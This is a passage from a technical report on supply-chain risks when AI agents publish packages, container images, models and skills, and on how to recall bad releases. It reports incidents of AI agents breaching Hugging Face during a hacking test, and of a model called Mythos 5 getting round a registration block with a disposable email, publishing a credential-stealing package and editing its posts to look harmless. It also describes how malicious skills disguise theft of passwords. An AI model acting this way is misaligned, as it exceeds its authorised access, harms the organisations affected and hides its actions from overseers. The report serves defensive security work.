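A log of the agent's session would give more detail than a trailer. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) recommends linking readable logs to the code changes and treating the person who directed the work as the author. But AI-written summaries of the logs sometimes left out or obscured the agent's decisions, so an operator should also keep the original log. It should be kept private because it may contain passwords.

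npm and PyPI attestations don't appear to have a standard field for agent involvement. If a registry added one and the workflow filled it in from commit trailers, the signature would show only that the trailer existed, not that it was accurate. GitHub could fill in the field itself for agents that run on its own service or use separate accounts, but it can't reliably distinguish a maintainer from an agent that uses the maintainer's login on the same laptop.

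Registries could more easily publish the information they already have about each upload. Santos-Grueiro recommends showing whether the publisher used a token, an interactive login or trusted publishing. npm's records also show when someone has approved a staged release with a second factor, and recent versions of pnpm treat this as stronger evidence than trusted publishing alone. Neither record shows whether an agent wrote the code, but publishers can't change these records as easily as they can change a commit trailer.

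| Record | Who supplies it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | The person or agent making the commit | Either can omit it or make it up, and combining commits can remove it |
| Session log | The agent's software or its operator | A summary can omit decisions, and the operator can edit the log |
| Agent field in an attestation (hypothetical) | The workflow or the build service | The workflow may copy a false trailer, and the service may mistake an agent for its user |
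| Method of upload | The registry | An agent may be using a person's login |
| Second-factor approval | The registry, after a maintainer approves | The maintainer may not have read the release, or an agent may have access to the second factor |

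## Container hubs, model hubs and skill directories

npm and PyPI never let a publisher replace a file that is already public. Container hubs and model hubs let publishers put new content under an old name, so a project can receive a different artifact even though nobody has touched its settings. Models and skills can also do harm without containing any malicious code, since a model can make bad forecasts and a skill can give bad instructions.

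### Container tags and digests

Suppose the maintainer of tide-tables also publishes a container image, harbor/tide-tables:2.4.1. The part after the colon is a tag. Anyone with upload rights can move the tag to another image, but they can't move the image's digest, or hash. If an agent uploads a broken image under the existing tag 2.4.1, a harbor that requests 2.4.1 after the upload will run a different program from one that requested it before.

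KICS, a tool from the security company Checkmarx, scans configuration files for security problems. Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks so far* (2026) reports that attackers logged in to Docker Hub with valid Checkmarx credentials at about 12:35 UTC on April 22, 2026. They moved five existing KICS tags, including "latest", to malicious images and created two new tags. The altered tool still scanned files, but it also sent the results, which often contain passwords, to the attackers.

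Docker noticed within about half an hour, because a new image had appeared without a matching release of the source code. The image's provenance listed an unfamiliar source repository that was a day old. Docker quarantined the KICS repository, later restored the image from March 3, and notified the "small number" of users who had downloaded a malicious one.

Half an hour was apparently long enough for the attack to reach another registry. According to *Checkmarx Supply Chain Attack* (McCarthy, 2026), the automatic updater Dependabot fetched the malicious image at Bitwarden, a password manager company. This exposed an npm publishing credential, which the attackers used to publish a malicious version of Bitwarden's command-line tool. Users downloaded that version 334 times in 93 minutes. McCarthy blames the KICS attack on Docker Hub credentials that still worked 30 days after Checkmarx first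 cleaned up an earlier break-in.

The Trivy attack a month earlier, which led to the malicious LiteLLM and Telnyx releases, lasted much longer on Docker Hub. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) dates the period of risk from March 19, 18:24 UTC, to March 23, 01:36 UTC. Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, deleted the first malicious image after about four hours. Five hours later, the attackers pointed the "latest" tag at malicious content again, and on March 22 they uploaded two more versions. Burckhardt (2026), of the security company Socket, reported that day that the new versions had no matching release on GitHub. Docker found the KICS images a month later through the same kind of mismatch.

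A project that had pinned either tool to an earlier digest would have kept the clean image. But a digest, like any hash, doesn't show who built an image or whether it works.

Docker Hub gives some companies a "Verified Publisher" badge after checking their identity, but the badge would not have helped here because the attackers uploaded through the publishers' own accounts. The Trivy images contained a password-stealing program that Burckhardt linked to earlier attacks by the same group, and a malware scanner could have recognized it. Docker writes that a scanner would have had no reason to flag the images, which is true of scanners that look for known flaws in an image's components.

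Signing is more useful against a stolen upload password. Docker rebuilds the images in its Hardened Images catalog from source and gives each one a signed provenance attestation. An attacker with Aqua Security's upload password could not change Docker's version of Trivy. Docker still had to block that version's automatic update to the compromised release, because the rebuild would have copied whatever was in the source.

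#### Errors in base images

Developers usually build a container image by adding their own program to a base image, which might contain a small Linux system and Python. Everything in the base becomes part of the new image.

Suppose an agent maintains a base image for harbor software and installs outdated time zone data in it. The tide-tables image and 30 others built on that base now show some times an hour late. Correcting the base image doesn't fix them, because each contains its own copy of the data. The maintainers of all 31 images have to rebuild and upload them, and then every harbor has to download the new image and restart the program. If tide-tables were an ordinary package, a fresh installation could pick up the corrected dependency without a new release.

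A rebuild can also repeat the error. If the build instructions pin the base by digest, someone has to change the digest first. If they use a tag, the build machine may reuse an old copy of the base unless it is set to check for a newer one. The maintainer can confirm that the fix arrived by checking the time zone data inside the finished image.

### Model files that run code

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine its output. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes pickle as the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Loading a pickle file runs the instructions it contains for rebuilding Python objects, and these can call other functions, including ones that delete files or open a network connection. A SafeTensors file contains only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, so it has no instructions to run.

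Since version 2.6, PyTorch has blocked most function calls in pickle files by default, but developers can turn this protection off. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) found that developers often bypass such safeguards or trust permissive defaults. Other formats are risky too. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* notes that models for Keras, another machine learning library, can contain code.

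Hugging Face scans every file each time someone changes a repository. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, this can take up to a few minutes. If a scan finds an unsafe file, the website warns visitors and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove it. The hub also lists the functions that a pickle file imports, and since October 2025 it has shown results from the scanning service VirusTotal (2025). An agent that downloads a model by name may never see the website's warning, so its operator should have it check the scan result first or accept only SafeTensors files.

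Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested how much scanners miss. Most scanners look for functions on a list of dangerous ones, so an attacker can evade them by using a similar function that isn't listed. Ali and Case instead loaded each model in a monitored process, gave it an artificial input and recorded its system calls. They examined 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, or about one in 2,600. They describe two of these as real-world malware. One of the two gave an attacker remote control of the machine and had been downloaded 108 times when they detected it, three days after upload.

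PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56% of the 41 models, and the best of the other scanners Ali and Case compared on this measure caught 93%. The comparison favors their tool because it leaves out any malicious model the tool missed. Hugging Face also uses several scanners, so together they may catch more than PickleScan does alone. The speed of Ali and Case's tool suggests that a hub could run models before releasing them. It took 12.3 seconds for a typical model and at most 35.5 seconds for 90% of models, far less than npm's five-minute scan.

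A stricter method allows only the functions that a particular kind of model needs. Ali and Case cite a tool that does this. In its test, the tool blocked all the malicious models but failed to load 20% of the harmless ones.

A safe weight format doesn't protect users from other files in the same repository. In May 2026, someone copied the description of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model into a lookalike repository and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (HiddenLayer, 2026) reports more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed the repository. An earlier version of the report called that number "likely artificially inflated", so it doesn't reliably show how many people ran the script.

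### Reused names and model signing

A Hugging Face model has a two-part name, such as harbor/surge-forecast, where the first part is the owner's account. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an owner deleted an account, anyone could register its name. A stranger could then upload a malicious model named surge-forecast, and every program that requested harbor/surge-forecast by name would download it.

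The change can happen without any interruption. Suppose the harbor company merges with another and asks an agent to move its models to the new company's account and delete the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so they keep working. If a stranger later registers "harbor" and recreates the model's name, the redirect stops and those requests return the stranger's model. The company can prevent this by keeping the old account open.

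Saraf and Balassiano demonstrated the problem on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offered models whose owners had left Hugging Face. The researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing remote-control code and gained access to the machines that ran them. Google has since begun checking daily for models without an owner and blocking their deployment.

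Web apps hosted on Hugging Face have a related weakness, which is that a stranger can sometimes claim a deleted app's address. An address joins the owner's name and the app's name with a hyphen, so harbor/tide-map and harbor-tide/map produce the same one. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 deleted apps in 30 days and found nine outside websites that still displayed a deleted app whose address could be claimed this way. There are probably more such websites, because the researchers could check only some.

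Users can avoid receiving a substitute by pinning a model to one commit of its repository. A stranger's new repository won't contain that commit, so the download fails.

A signature offers similar protection and also works for later versions. It normally covers a list of each file's hash, and shows that the files haven't changed since a named person or workflow signed them. Someone who takes over an abandoned name cannot produce the original owner's signature. As with an attestation, users have to know whose signature to expect, and few seem to check. Nguyen and colleagues analyzed the recurring ways in which open-source projects used models flagged as unsafe, and found no sign that the projects verified where a model came from.

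### Harmful behavior in a clean file

A signature also doesn't show whether a model works properly. Suppose an agent trains surge-forecast, a model that predicts how far a storm will raise the water, on measurements that mix feet and meters. The agent publishes the model as a signed SafeTensors file. The file can't run code, its signature is valid and it passes every malware scan, but some harbors get forecasts that are far too low.

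The maintainer could find this error by comparing the forecasts with past storms. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally until it receives a particular input. Someone who doesn't know the input could run thousands of tests without seeing the bad behavior. Some scanners look for suspicious structures, but a model with an ordinary structure can still contain harmful weights.

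Other developers may then fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a narrower purpose. A harbor in Norway might fine-tune surge-forecast on its own measurements. The new model starts with the old one's weights and can inherit its errors, although the extra training may reduce or remove those errors.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the use of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. About 22% appeared in the code of at least one public project, and the flagged models had 419 fine-tuned descendants. One flagged sentiment classifier had more than 655,000 downloads and 24 descendants. It was part of 82 hosted apps, and five projects had built it into container images.

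These numbers don't measure how often harmful behavior survives fine-tuning. A flag may mean only that a model's file format can run code, and the study traced family relationships between models without testing how the descendants behave. It also relied on tags that name a model's parent, so it would have missed copies without such tags.

When the maintainer corrects surge-forecast, the Norwegian harbor has to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version. This is like rebuilding a container image after its base image changes, but it can cost much more and require training data that the harbor no longer has. Before starting, the harbor can test its own model for the error, in case the original fine-tuning removed it.

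### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Users who download a model by name also depend on the hub to send them what the publisher uploaded. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got far enough into Hugging Face's systems to put that at risk. The agents were taking a hacking test and thought the hub might hold the solutions.

According to OpenAI, the agents found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and uploaded a dataset that made the hub's servers reveal secrets. The servers process new datasets automatically, so nobody had to download it. The agents used a second weakness to run their own commands. In less than 13 hours, they went from one server process to administrator access on several groups of servers.

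The agents apparently did not alter any model or package that other people use. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. A later summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), states that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to the test. The agents could write to Hugging Face's own source code and proposed a change, but it was closed and did not reach a release. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the company's published images and packages matched their expected digests.

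The agents published their own datasets on the hub and used public dataset repositories to store stolen data and pass commands. On another service, which OpenAI doesn't name, an agent used someone's exposed credentials to add a tag to an existing container repository.

The evidence that nothing else changed comes mainly from Hugging Face, and noze pointed out that no independent forensic investigation had confirmed it. Users who had recorded their models' hashes before July could check by downloading the models again and comparing the hashes.

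### Skills and tool servers

What a skill does depends partly on the agent that reads it. Suppose an agent publishes a skill for updating tide tables that begins "clear the old data folder". One agent might delete only downloaded tide tables, while another deletes the harbor's own measurements. A test with one agent therefore doesn't show that the skill is safe with others. The publisher can run the skill with several agents on a copy of a real project and compare which files each one changes.

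Malicious skills exploit the same dependence on the reader. *MalSkillBench* (2026) explains that a skill runs while an agent is working on a user's task, so its author can present a harmful step as part of that task, for example by describing the reading of passwords as "authentication setup". One skill changed the agent's settings so that every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. After removing such a skill, the user also has to check the agent's settings.

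#### How many skills are malicious

Four scans of public directories give very different rates. The security company Snyk examined skills from ClawHub, the directory for the agent OpenClaw. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) started from a much larger collection and confirmed malicious skills by their behavior. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned seven directories. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned three and counted skills that hid a harmful purpose behind a useful one.

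| Scan | Skills examined | Malicious skills found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 | 82 | 0.06% |

The last figure is a minimum, because people reviewed only a sample of the skills the scan flagged. All four shares depend on a few busy publishers. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the activity in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, and VirusTotal (2026) analyzed 314 skills from a single ClawHub user who regularly distributed malware. Banning one account could therefore change a directory's rate considerably. The shares count listings, not installations, so they don't measure how likely a user is to install a malicious skill.

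Careless skills seem to be more common than malicious ones. Snyk found at least one critical security problem in 534 skills, or 13.4%. Even if these include all 76 malicious skills, that leaves 458 others. VirusTotal attributes many such problems to people who quickly generate code with AI and publish it without thinking about security. Of the figures here, Snyk's comes closest to a rate of agent mistakes, but it doesn't show how many of the skills an agent wrote or whether any of them harmed a user.

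#### What the directories check

In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. After reports of malicious skills in February, ClawHub began scanning every new skill with VirusTotal and its own tool, ClawScan, and blocking downloads of skills flagged as malicious, according to Unit 42. The scan report appears on the skill's page.

These checks miss some malware. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked. ClawHub's operators then deleted them and banned the accounts. The scan in *MalSkills* found 400 malicious skills, 262 of them in three directories that claim to have security checks. But a third of the skills it flagged were not malicious, so a directory that automatically blocked everything such a tool flagged would also block many legitimate publishers.

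OpenSourceMalware describes a campaign that got around a directory's scan by keeping its malware on outside websites. One account published 37 skills as part of the campaign. The scanner checked only the skills' text, and the attacker could change the websites at any time. A directory could reduce this risk by requiring skills to include everything they need, though many legitimate skills have to fetch current information. Scans also don't catch invented package names such as react-codeshift.

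A tool server is a program that gives an agent extra functions, such as searching a database, and describes each one in text that the agent reads. Some directories of tool servers list packages on npm or PyPI, where those registries' controls apply. Others list the address of a server that its owner runs. The owner can change that server's behavior or descriptions without publishing a release, so users can't pin a version. An agent's operator can save the descriptions when first connecting and require approval if they change, but this doesn't detect changes in what the functions do.

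### How five registries compare

Model hubs have recently adopted some of package registries' publishing controls. Hugging Face introduced trusted publishing on June 8, 2026 (Hugging Face, *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN*, 2026), three years after PyPI (2023). Four days later, it added service accounts for organizations on its Enterprise plan (Hugging Face, *Changelog*, 2026). These accounts belong to the organization instead of a person. An operator who gives an agent its own service account can limit the agent to one task and distinguish its uploads from those of employees.

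The table compares the main controls for ordinary public uploads.

| Registry | Publisher checks | Hold before release | Attestation | Can content change under the same name? | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Second factor, token or trusted publishing | Malware scan, typically about five minutes; human approval if the maintainer requires it | Optional; usually automatic with trusted publishing from a public repository | No, and nobody can reuse a version number | npm removes malicious releases |
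| PyPI | Two-factor authentication on accounts; uploads by token or trusted publishing | None | Optional | Nobody can replace a file, but publishers can add files for 14 days | PyPI quarantines or removes projects |
| Docker Hub | Account credentials; identity check for companies with a badge | None | Optional; included with Docker Hardened Images | Yes for a tag, no for a digest | Publishers delete images, and Docker can quarantine a repository |
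| Hugging Face | Account credentials or trusted publishing | None; scanning follows each change | Optional signed commits | Yes for a model's name, no for a commit | The hub warns users and can remove a repository |
| ClawHub | GitHub account | Automatic scan; flagged skills blocked from download | No standard attestation | Skills have versions, but outside pages they refer to can change | ClawHub deletes skills and bans accounts |

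## Removing a bad release

Some bad releases get past the scan, the approver and the waiting period, and somebody then has to remove them. Deleting the file isn't enough, because the agent may still be publishing and other people may already have copies.

### The order of the response

Suppose an agent publishes version 2.4.1 of tide-tables to PyPI on Friday, with start-up code that deletes users' documents, and the maintainer, who also operates the agent, discovers this on Sunday. The table gives a workable order of steps for the maintainer and the registry.

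| Step | Operator | Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Stop further publishing | Stop the agent and cancel its publishing credential | Refuse new uploads to the project |
| Block installation | Withdraw the release and report it to the registry | Quarantine the project or remove the release |
| Revoke other credentials | Cancel every secret in the archive or within the agent's reach | Cancel the account's remaining tokens if someone has stolen one |
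| Issue an advisory | List the affected versions, their hashes, the hours they were available and what users should do | Pass the details to public databases such as OSV |
| Tell those affected | Write to known users and post a notice on the project's page | Warn the maintainers of packages that require the bad version |
| Replace the release | Test a corrected version and publish it under a new number | Lift the quarantine |

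Stopping the agent comes first because it could undo the later steps, for example by publishing the same code again as 2.4.2.

If a release leaks a password, the owner should cancel the password before doing anything else, because mirrors copy the release faster than anyone can withdraw it. In an old post, *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!*, npm explains that several thousand mirrors copy each new public package within two or three seconds.

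The operator should save the archive and the agent's log before removing anything. *PEP 763* (Woodruff and Challande, 2024), a proposal to limit deletions on PyPI, points out that outsiders can't easily investigate a deleted release and can't tell whether the maintainer meant well or was hiding evidence.

### Four ways to withdraw a release

Deprecating a release attaches a warning to it but leaves it available. Installers skip a yanked release unless a project specifies that exact version. Unpublishing, which PyPI calls deletion, removes the files from the registry. Quarantine blocks a whole project while administrators review it.

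| Measure | Who can do it | How fast | Can new users install the release? | Do installs pinned to it still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecating (npm) | Maintainer | At once, unless npm's malware scan is still pending | Yes, with a warning | Yes, with a warning |
| Yanking (PyPI) | Maintainer | At once | Only by asking for that exact version | Usually |
| Unpublishing (npm) | Maintainer, under strict conditions, or npm | At once if the conditions are met | No | No |
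| Deletion (PyPI) | Maintainer or administrators | At once | No | No |
| Quarantine (PyPI) | Administrators or an automatic system | Usually within hours of a report | No | No, and the project's other versions fail too |

npm recommends deprecation over unpublishing because it doesn't break anyone's software. Its weakness is that people may never see the warning. The maintainers of codecov, a Python package for reporting test results, deprecated it long before they deleted it in April 2023. Many users were still surprised, because the warnings had appeared only in the logs of automated builds. An agent that installs packages may also see such a warning and carry on.

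Yanking a release protects new users more than those who already require that exact version. According to the Python Packaging User Guide's *File Yanking*, an installer must skip a yanked release if another version meets the project's requirements. It can still install the release for a project that requires that exact version, because somebody chose the version earlier and a computer is only repeating the choice. PyPI's *Yanking* recommends yanking releases that are broken, incompatible or insecure, and encourages maintainers to give a reason, which installers can read.

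Yanking is too weak for a release that deletes documents, because a harbor that recorded 2.4.1 in its lockfile on Saturday would still install it on every new machine. The choice is harder if 2.4.1 only gives high-water times that are 20 minutes late. Deleting the release would make the harbor's next installation fail, which would alert the harbor but might also take its website offline. Yanking it would keep the website running, but with the wrong times.

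Quarantine stops pinned installs, but it also blocks the harmless version 2.4.0. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Project Status Markers* specifies that a registry must not accept uploads to a quarantined project or offer any of its files. The maintainer therefore can't publish a fix until an administrator lifts the quarantine. PyPI chose to block whole projects because most malware arrives in a new project with a single release, and it accepted that this would occasionally disrupt established projects.

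### Why registries restrict deletion

In March 2016, the programmer Azer Koçulu lost a dispute with the messaging company Kik over the name of his npm package "kik". On March 22 he unpublished that package and 272 others without warning. One was left-pad, a few lines of code that add characters to the start of a piece of text. Thousands of projects depended on it, most of them indirectly, and npm soon recorded hundreds of failed installations a minute.

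Another developer published an identical left-pad within ten minutes, but had to give it a new version number, 1.0.0. Installations kept failing because line-numbers, a package that several popular tools used, was pinned to version 0.0.3. npm restored 0.0.3 from a backup about two and a half hours after the trouble began.

npm responded by limiting unpublishing to a version's first 24 hours. After that, its staff had to check whether the removal would break other packages. The current policy allows a maintainer to unpublish a new package within 72 hours if no other public package depends on it. An older package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. If one public travel package depends on the JavaScript version of tide-tables, its maintainer can't meet these conditions and has to deprecate the bad release or ask npm to remove it.

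The check for dependent packages misses private applications, so a package with no visible users may still have many. In 2016, npm illustrated this with an imaginary consultancy whose private applications rely on a package but aren't counted. A harbor's website would be missed for the same reason.

PyPI has left deletion to project owners. In July 2022, the maintainer of atomicwrites, a package for saving files safely, deleted the project to remove its "critical" label, without realizing that this would delete every release. Projects such as the testing tool pytest broke, and administrators had to restore the package by hand. An agent could just as easily misunderstand what deleting a project does.

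Woodruff and Challande proposed that PyPI allow deletion only in the first 72 hours, with an exception for test versions. They found that 9 of the 13 registries they compared already restricted deletion. They couldn't copy npm's check for whether other packages depend on the one being deleted, because PyPI doesn't reliably have that information. Such a check also lets strangers prevent a deletion, as when someone published an npm package called "everything" that depended on every public package, so none of them passed the check. Woodruff and Challande withdrew the proposal in September 2025, after discussion raised doubts about whether Python's process for technical standards was the right place to set PyPI's policy.

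### Trusted reporters and removal times

PyPI introduced quarantine in August 2024. Before that, administrators who received a malware report could only delete the whole project, which they could rarely undo. At the time, PyPI had one full-time security employee and relied on volunteers at night and on weekends. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) reports that by the end of December, administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and cleared only one, whose owner had removed code that broke PyPI's rules.

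That post also proposed an automatic version. Any logged-in user can report a project as malware, but PyPI gives more weight to reports from a group of security researchers it trusts. Under the proposal, two reports would quarantine a project if at least one came from a trusted researcher. This would prevent other users from blocking a rival's package on their own. PyPI has since adopted an automatic system, which blocked Telnyx in March 2026. The current rule may differ from the 2024 proposal. PyPI promised in its incident report to explain how the system works in a later post.

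An automated response can still take time. The bad Telnyx release stayed available for nearly two hours after the first report, presumably because the system hadn't yet received enough trusted reports to act.

In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of its malware reports within 4 hours of receiving them, and the slowest took 4 days. These times leave out how long the malware was online before it was reported. Santos-Grueiro measured from publication instead. Among the 41 malicious releases in that study, those with a known removal time stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and at most 2.5 days.

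Neither set covers honest mistakes such as a wrong tide time, which nobody is likely to report as malware. The registry depends on the maintainer to act on those.

### Copies that removal does not reach

A registry can remove a release only from its own servers. When a maintainer unpublishes an npm package, npm sends a deletion notice to mirrors, but it can't make them act on it. PyPI's mirrors get no formal notice, according to *IntelliRadar* (2024), which describes a tool for collecting reports of malicious packages. The tool found more than 1,000 malicious packages on public PyPI mirrors, including those of Tsinghua University and the technology company Tencent. Users had downloaded one of them from mirrors more than 600 times.

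The registry for the Go language shows the problem more clearly, because Google runs a public proxy that deliberately keeps old copies so that builds continue to work. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) examines a campaign that had spread 2,289 malicious versions of Go modules (packages). In one group, 74 had disappeared from GitHub by June 2025, but the proxy still served all of them a month later. After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions on the proxy.

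Bae and Yagemann want registries to publish a machine-readable record of each removed version and when it was removed. A company could then have its cache check the record every hour and delete matching files. Without such a record, somebody at the company has to hear about the bad release and search for it.

Lockfiles and container images keep a bad release in use even longer. A harbor that updated its lockfile on Saturday will keep requesting 2.4.1, and its cache may supply the file after PyPI has deleted it. The installer may not recheck a version that the lockfile already names. pnpm 10, for example, applies its provenance rule only when it selects a version. An image built on Saturday contains its own copy and doesn't need a registry. To remove the release, the harbor has to change the lockfile, clear the cache, rebuild the image and restart the program. It can recover the deleted documents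 only if it has a backup.

Removal also doesn't stop language models from recommending a package. Churilov found models still suggesting the names of 23 removed malware packages. Thirteen were on npm, which had put a harmless placeholder under each name. The other ten were on PyPI, which had left nothing in their place, so anyone could register the names that PyPI had not prohibited.

### How the operator finds out

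PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but neither Anthropic nor the affected organizations it contacted had noticed anything before Anthropic's July review. The review covered 141,006 old test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began.

The late discovery mattered, even though the registry had acted quickly, because the package had already sent a security company's credentials to the model. Removing the package from PyPI did not cancel those credentials. If the package was mlflow-ui, Anthropic warned the affected organizations nine days after the upload.

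Anthropic had a complete record of the run, but nobody had looked at it. The record would also be hard to use for a recall, because someone would first have to find the uploads among its 1,881 actions. An operator needs a separate log with one short entry for each upload.

| Entry | Example | Use in a recall |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and artifact name | PyPI, tide-tables | Shows where to withdraw the release |
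| Version | 2.4.1 | Lets users search their lockfiles |
| Hash of each file | SHA-256 hashes of the wheel and the source archive | Finds copies in mirrors, caches and images, even renamed ones |
| Credential used | Token "tide-agent-3" | Shows what to cancel and which other packages it could publish |
| Time | November 20, 2026, 18:04 UTC | Marks the start of the exposure window |

The log should contain the token's label and never the token itself. It should also include yanks, deletions and changes of label, since an agent can do damage with those too. A program outside the agent's control has to write the log. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 edited its own earlier posts to make them look harmless, and an agent could edit a log in the same way.

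The operator can compare the log daily with the registry's public list of releases. A release of tide-tables that is missing from the log was published with a forgotten credential, or by a thief or a colleague. This comparison would not have caught Mythos 5, which opened its own account and published under a name nobody was watching. An alert for any upload from the agent's network to a public registry would have caught it without anyone having to judge the model's reasoning.

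### Whether an agent should withdraw its own release

An agent that notices its own mistake can act while its operator is asleep. By the earlier figures for tide-tables, a faulty version gets about 6,600 downloads in two days but about 23 in ten minutes.

However, the agent might mistakenly withdraw a good release if a test fails because of a network problem. Someone could also trick it into yanking a security fix, which would send installers back to the vulnerable version. Even a justified withdrawal can break software that depends on the release. If a harbor's website requires tide-tables 2.4.1 or later, yanking 2.4.1 leaves it with no acceptable version until the maintainer publishes 2.4.2.

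A maintainer can quickly reverse a yank or a deprecation, but an unpublish on npm is permanent. Deletion also destroys evidence, which is especially concerning when the agent that made the mistake is the one deleting. It is therefore reasonable to let an agent deprecate or yank a version that it published itself in the past few hours, provided it alerts a person at the same time. A person should decide on anything older and on every deletion.

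On npm, an agent can deprecate a release with a stage-only token. PyPI's instructions for yanking a release use the project's management page, which requires a login. That login would also let the agent delete the project, so on PyPI the agent should send the maintainer an urgent message with a link to the page.

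## Whether artifacts published by agents need separate controls

Most of the controls described so far apply equally to all releases, whether or not an agent published them. Registries could also set extra rules for agents, but these make sense only if agents cause problems that the general rules miss and registries can tell which publishers are agents.

### The case for separate controls

Some registry defenses work because people get tired. A bot check takes an honest newcomer a few minutes, and someone with a doubtful plan may give up. Mythos 5 kept trying for well over a thousand actions. Anthropic reports that when the model couldn't get the phone number it needed to register an email address, it found a free, disposable email provider that PyPI had not blocked. A person would probably have stopped much earlier to ask whether the exercise was supposed to be this hard.

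Agents also work at any hour. An agent that publishes a faulty version of the tide-tables package at 3 a.m. on a Sunday can publish 50 other packages before its operator wakes up.

Agents' mistakes are also more alike than people's. Thousands of operators use the same few models and tools, so one flaw can appear in many unrelated projects. Churilov found that five models all invented the same 104 package names, and Lakera found Claude Code's settings file in 428 npm packages. If registries knew which agent had published each release, they could spot a repeated mistake early and alert the agent's developer.

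The most serious problem is an account with no person behind it. If a maintainer's agent publishes a bad version of tide-tables, PyPI can write to the maintainer, who can stop the agent and warn users. For Mythos 5's account, PyPI had only an email address that the model had set up for itself. The OpenInfra Foundation's *ai policy*, which covers open-source infrastructure projects and was last revised in September 2026, bars purely autonomous contributions because nobody is accountable for maintaining them, not because the contributor used a tool.

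Operators may not control their agents' access to registries well enough on their own. OpenUK, a British open-source organization, argues that an agent with write access to a registry is a privileged actor, but that few teams control its access as they would a new employee's.

### The case against

A registry can't reliably recognize an agent. When an agent runs the upload command with a maintainer's token, PyPI receives the same request that the maintainer or an ordinary script would send. Trusted publishing identifies the workflow, but not who or what started it. Asking agents to identify themselves wouldn't solve this, because nobody could check the answer. According to a 2026 proposal for a new group at W3C, the web standards organization, there is no agreed way to verify an agent's identity or who controls it.

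An agent's release is also hard to define. Suppose an agent writes a fix for tide-tables, a person merges it and a workflow publishes it. In another project, a person writes the fix and an agent only runs the upload command. A rule for agents has to specify which of these it covers, and much legitimate publishing has been automated for years.

The same difficulty arose with *Add AI Contribution Policy for OpenSSF Technical Initiatives* (justaugustus, 2026), which proposed banning fully autonomous contributions to Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) projects by default. Tracy Ragan warned in a comment that the line between automation and autonomy was still moving and that the ban could obstruct bots that update dependencies. A revised draft exempts bots approved by the foundation before the policy takes effect.

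People make the same mistakes as agents. The programmer who unpublished left-pad broke thousands of projects, and a rule only for agents would not have applied to him. Nobody appears to have measured whether agents' releases contain serious faults more often than people's do.

Extra rules for agents could make it harder for registries to tell which releases come from agents. If releases from declared agents have to wait three days and others don't, an operator in a hurry will let the agent publish from a person's account.

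Critics of self-declaration also point out that only honest publishers declare anything. This is a strong objection to a label for malware but a weaker one here, because operators don't intend their agents' mistakes, and many of them would follow a reasonable rule. The harder problem is an agent that publishes without its operator's knowledge. Anthropic would presumably have complied with a labeling rule at PyPI, but it didn't know that Mythos 5 was publishing anything.

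### What the registries' terms say

The four large registries already have rules on automation, though most of these rules predate today's agents. The table summarizes npm's terms (2022), PyPI's *Terms of Service* (2025), Docker's terms (2026) and Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022).

| Registry | Who may open an account | Automated use | Who answers for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm | Anyone aged 13 or over with a valid email address | Allowed through the command-line tool and public programming interfaces, but not on the website | The holder, even for unauthorized actions, until they report a break-in or close the account |
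| PyPI | A human; bots may not register | Allowed with upload tokens; separate machine accounts only if they are older than the features that replaced them | The user |
| Docker Hub | Anyone aged 13 or over who gives accurate details | Only as Docker permits, for example through documented interfaces | The user |
| Hugging Face | A person aged 13 or over, or a registered legal entity | No unauthorized bot interfaces or excessive bulk activity | The account holder |

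The Hugging Face entry on automation comes from a separate content policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*. Docker's terms list "agents" with robots, spiders and scrapers, so the word may mean any automated program.

None of these terms sets separate rules for an agent that publishes through its operator's account. Hugging Face even encourages agents to use its hub, and it documents a command-line tool and a set of skills made for them.

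PyPI's existing rule against accounts registered by bots did not stop Mythos 5 from registering one. PyPI's definition of a user includes a company that directs the use of an account, which might make Anthropic responsible for the package. But PyPI had no way of knowing which company to contact.

npm's ban on automating its website could matter for staged publishing. An agent that opened the website and approved its own release there would probably break the terms as well as defeat the purpose of the approval.

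### npm's dual-use declaration

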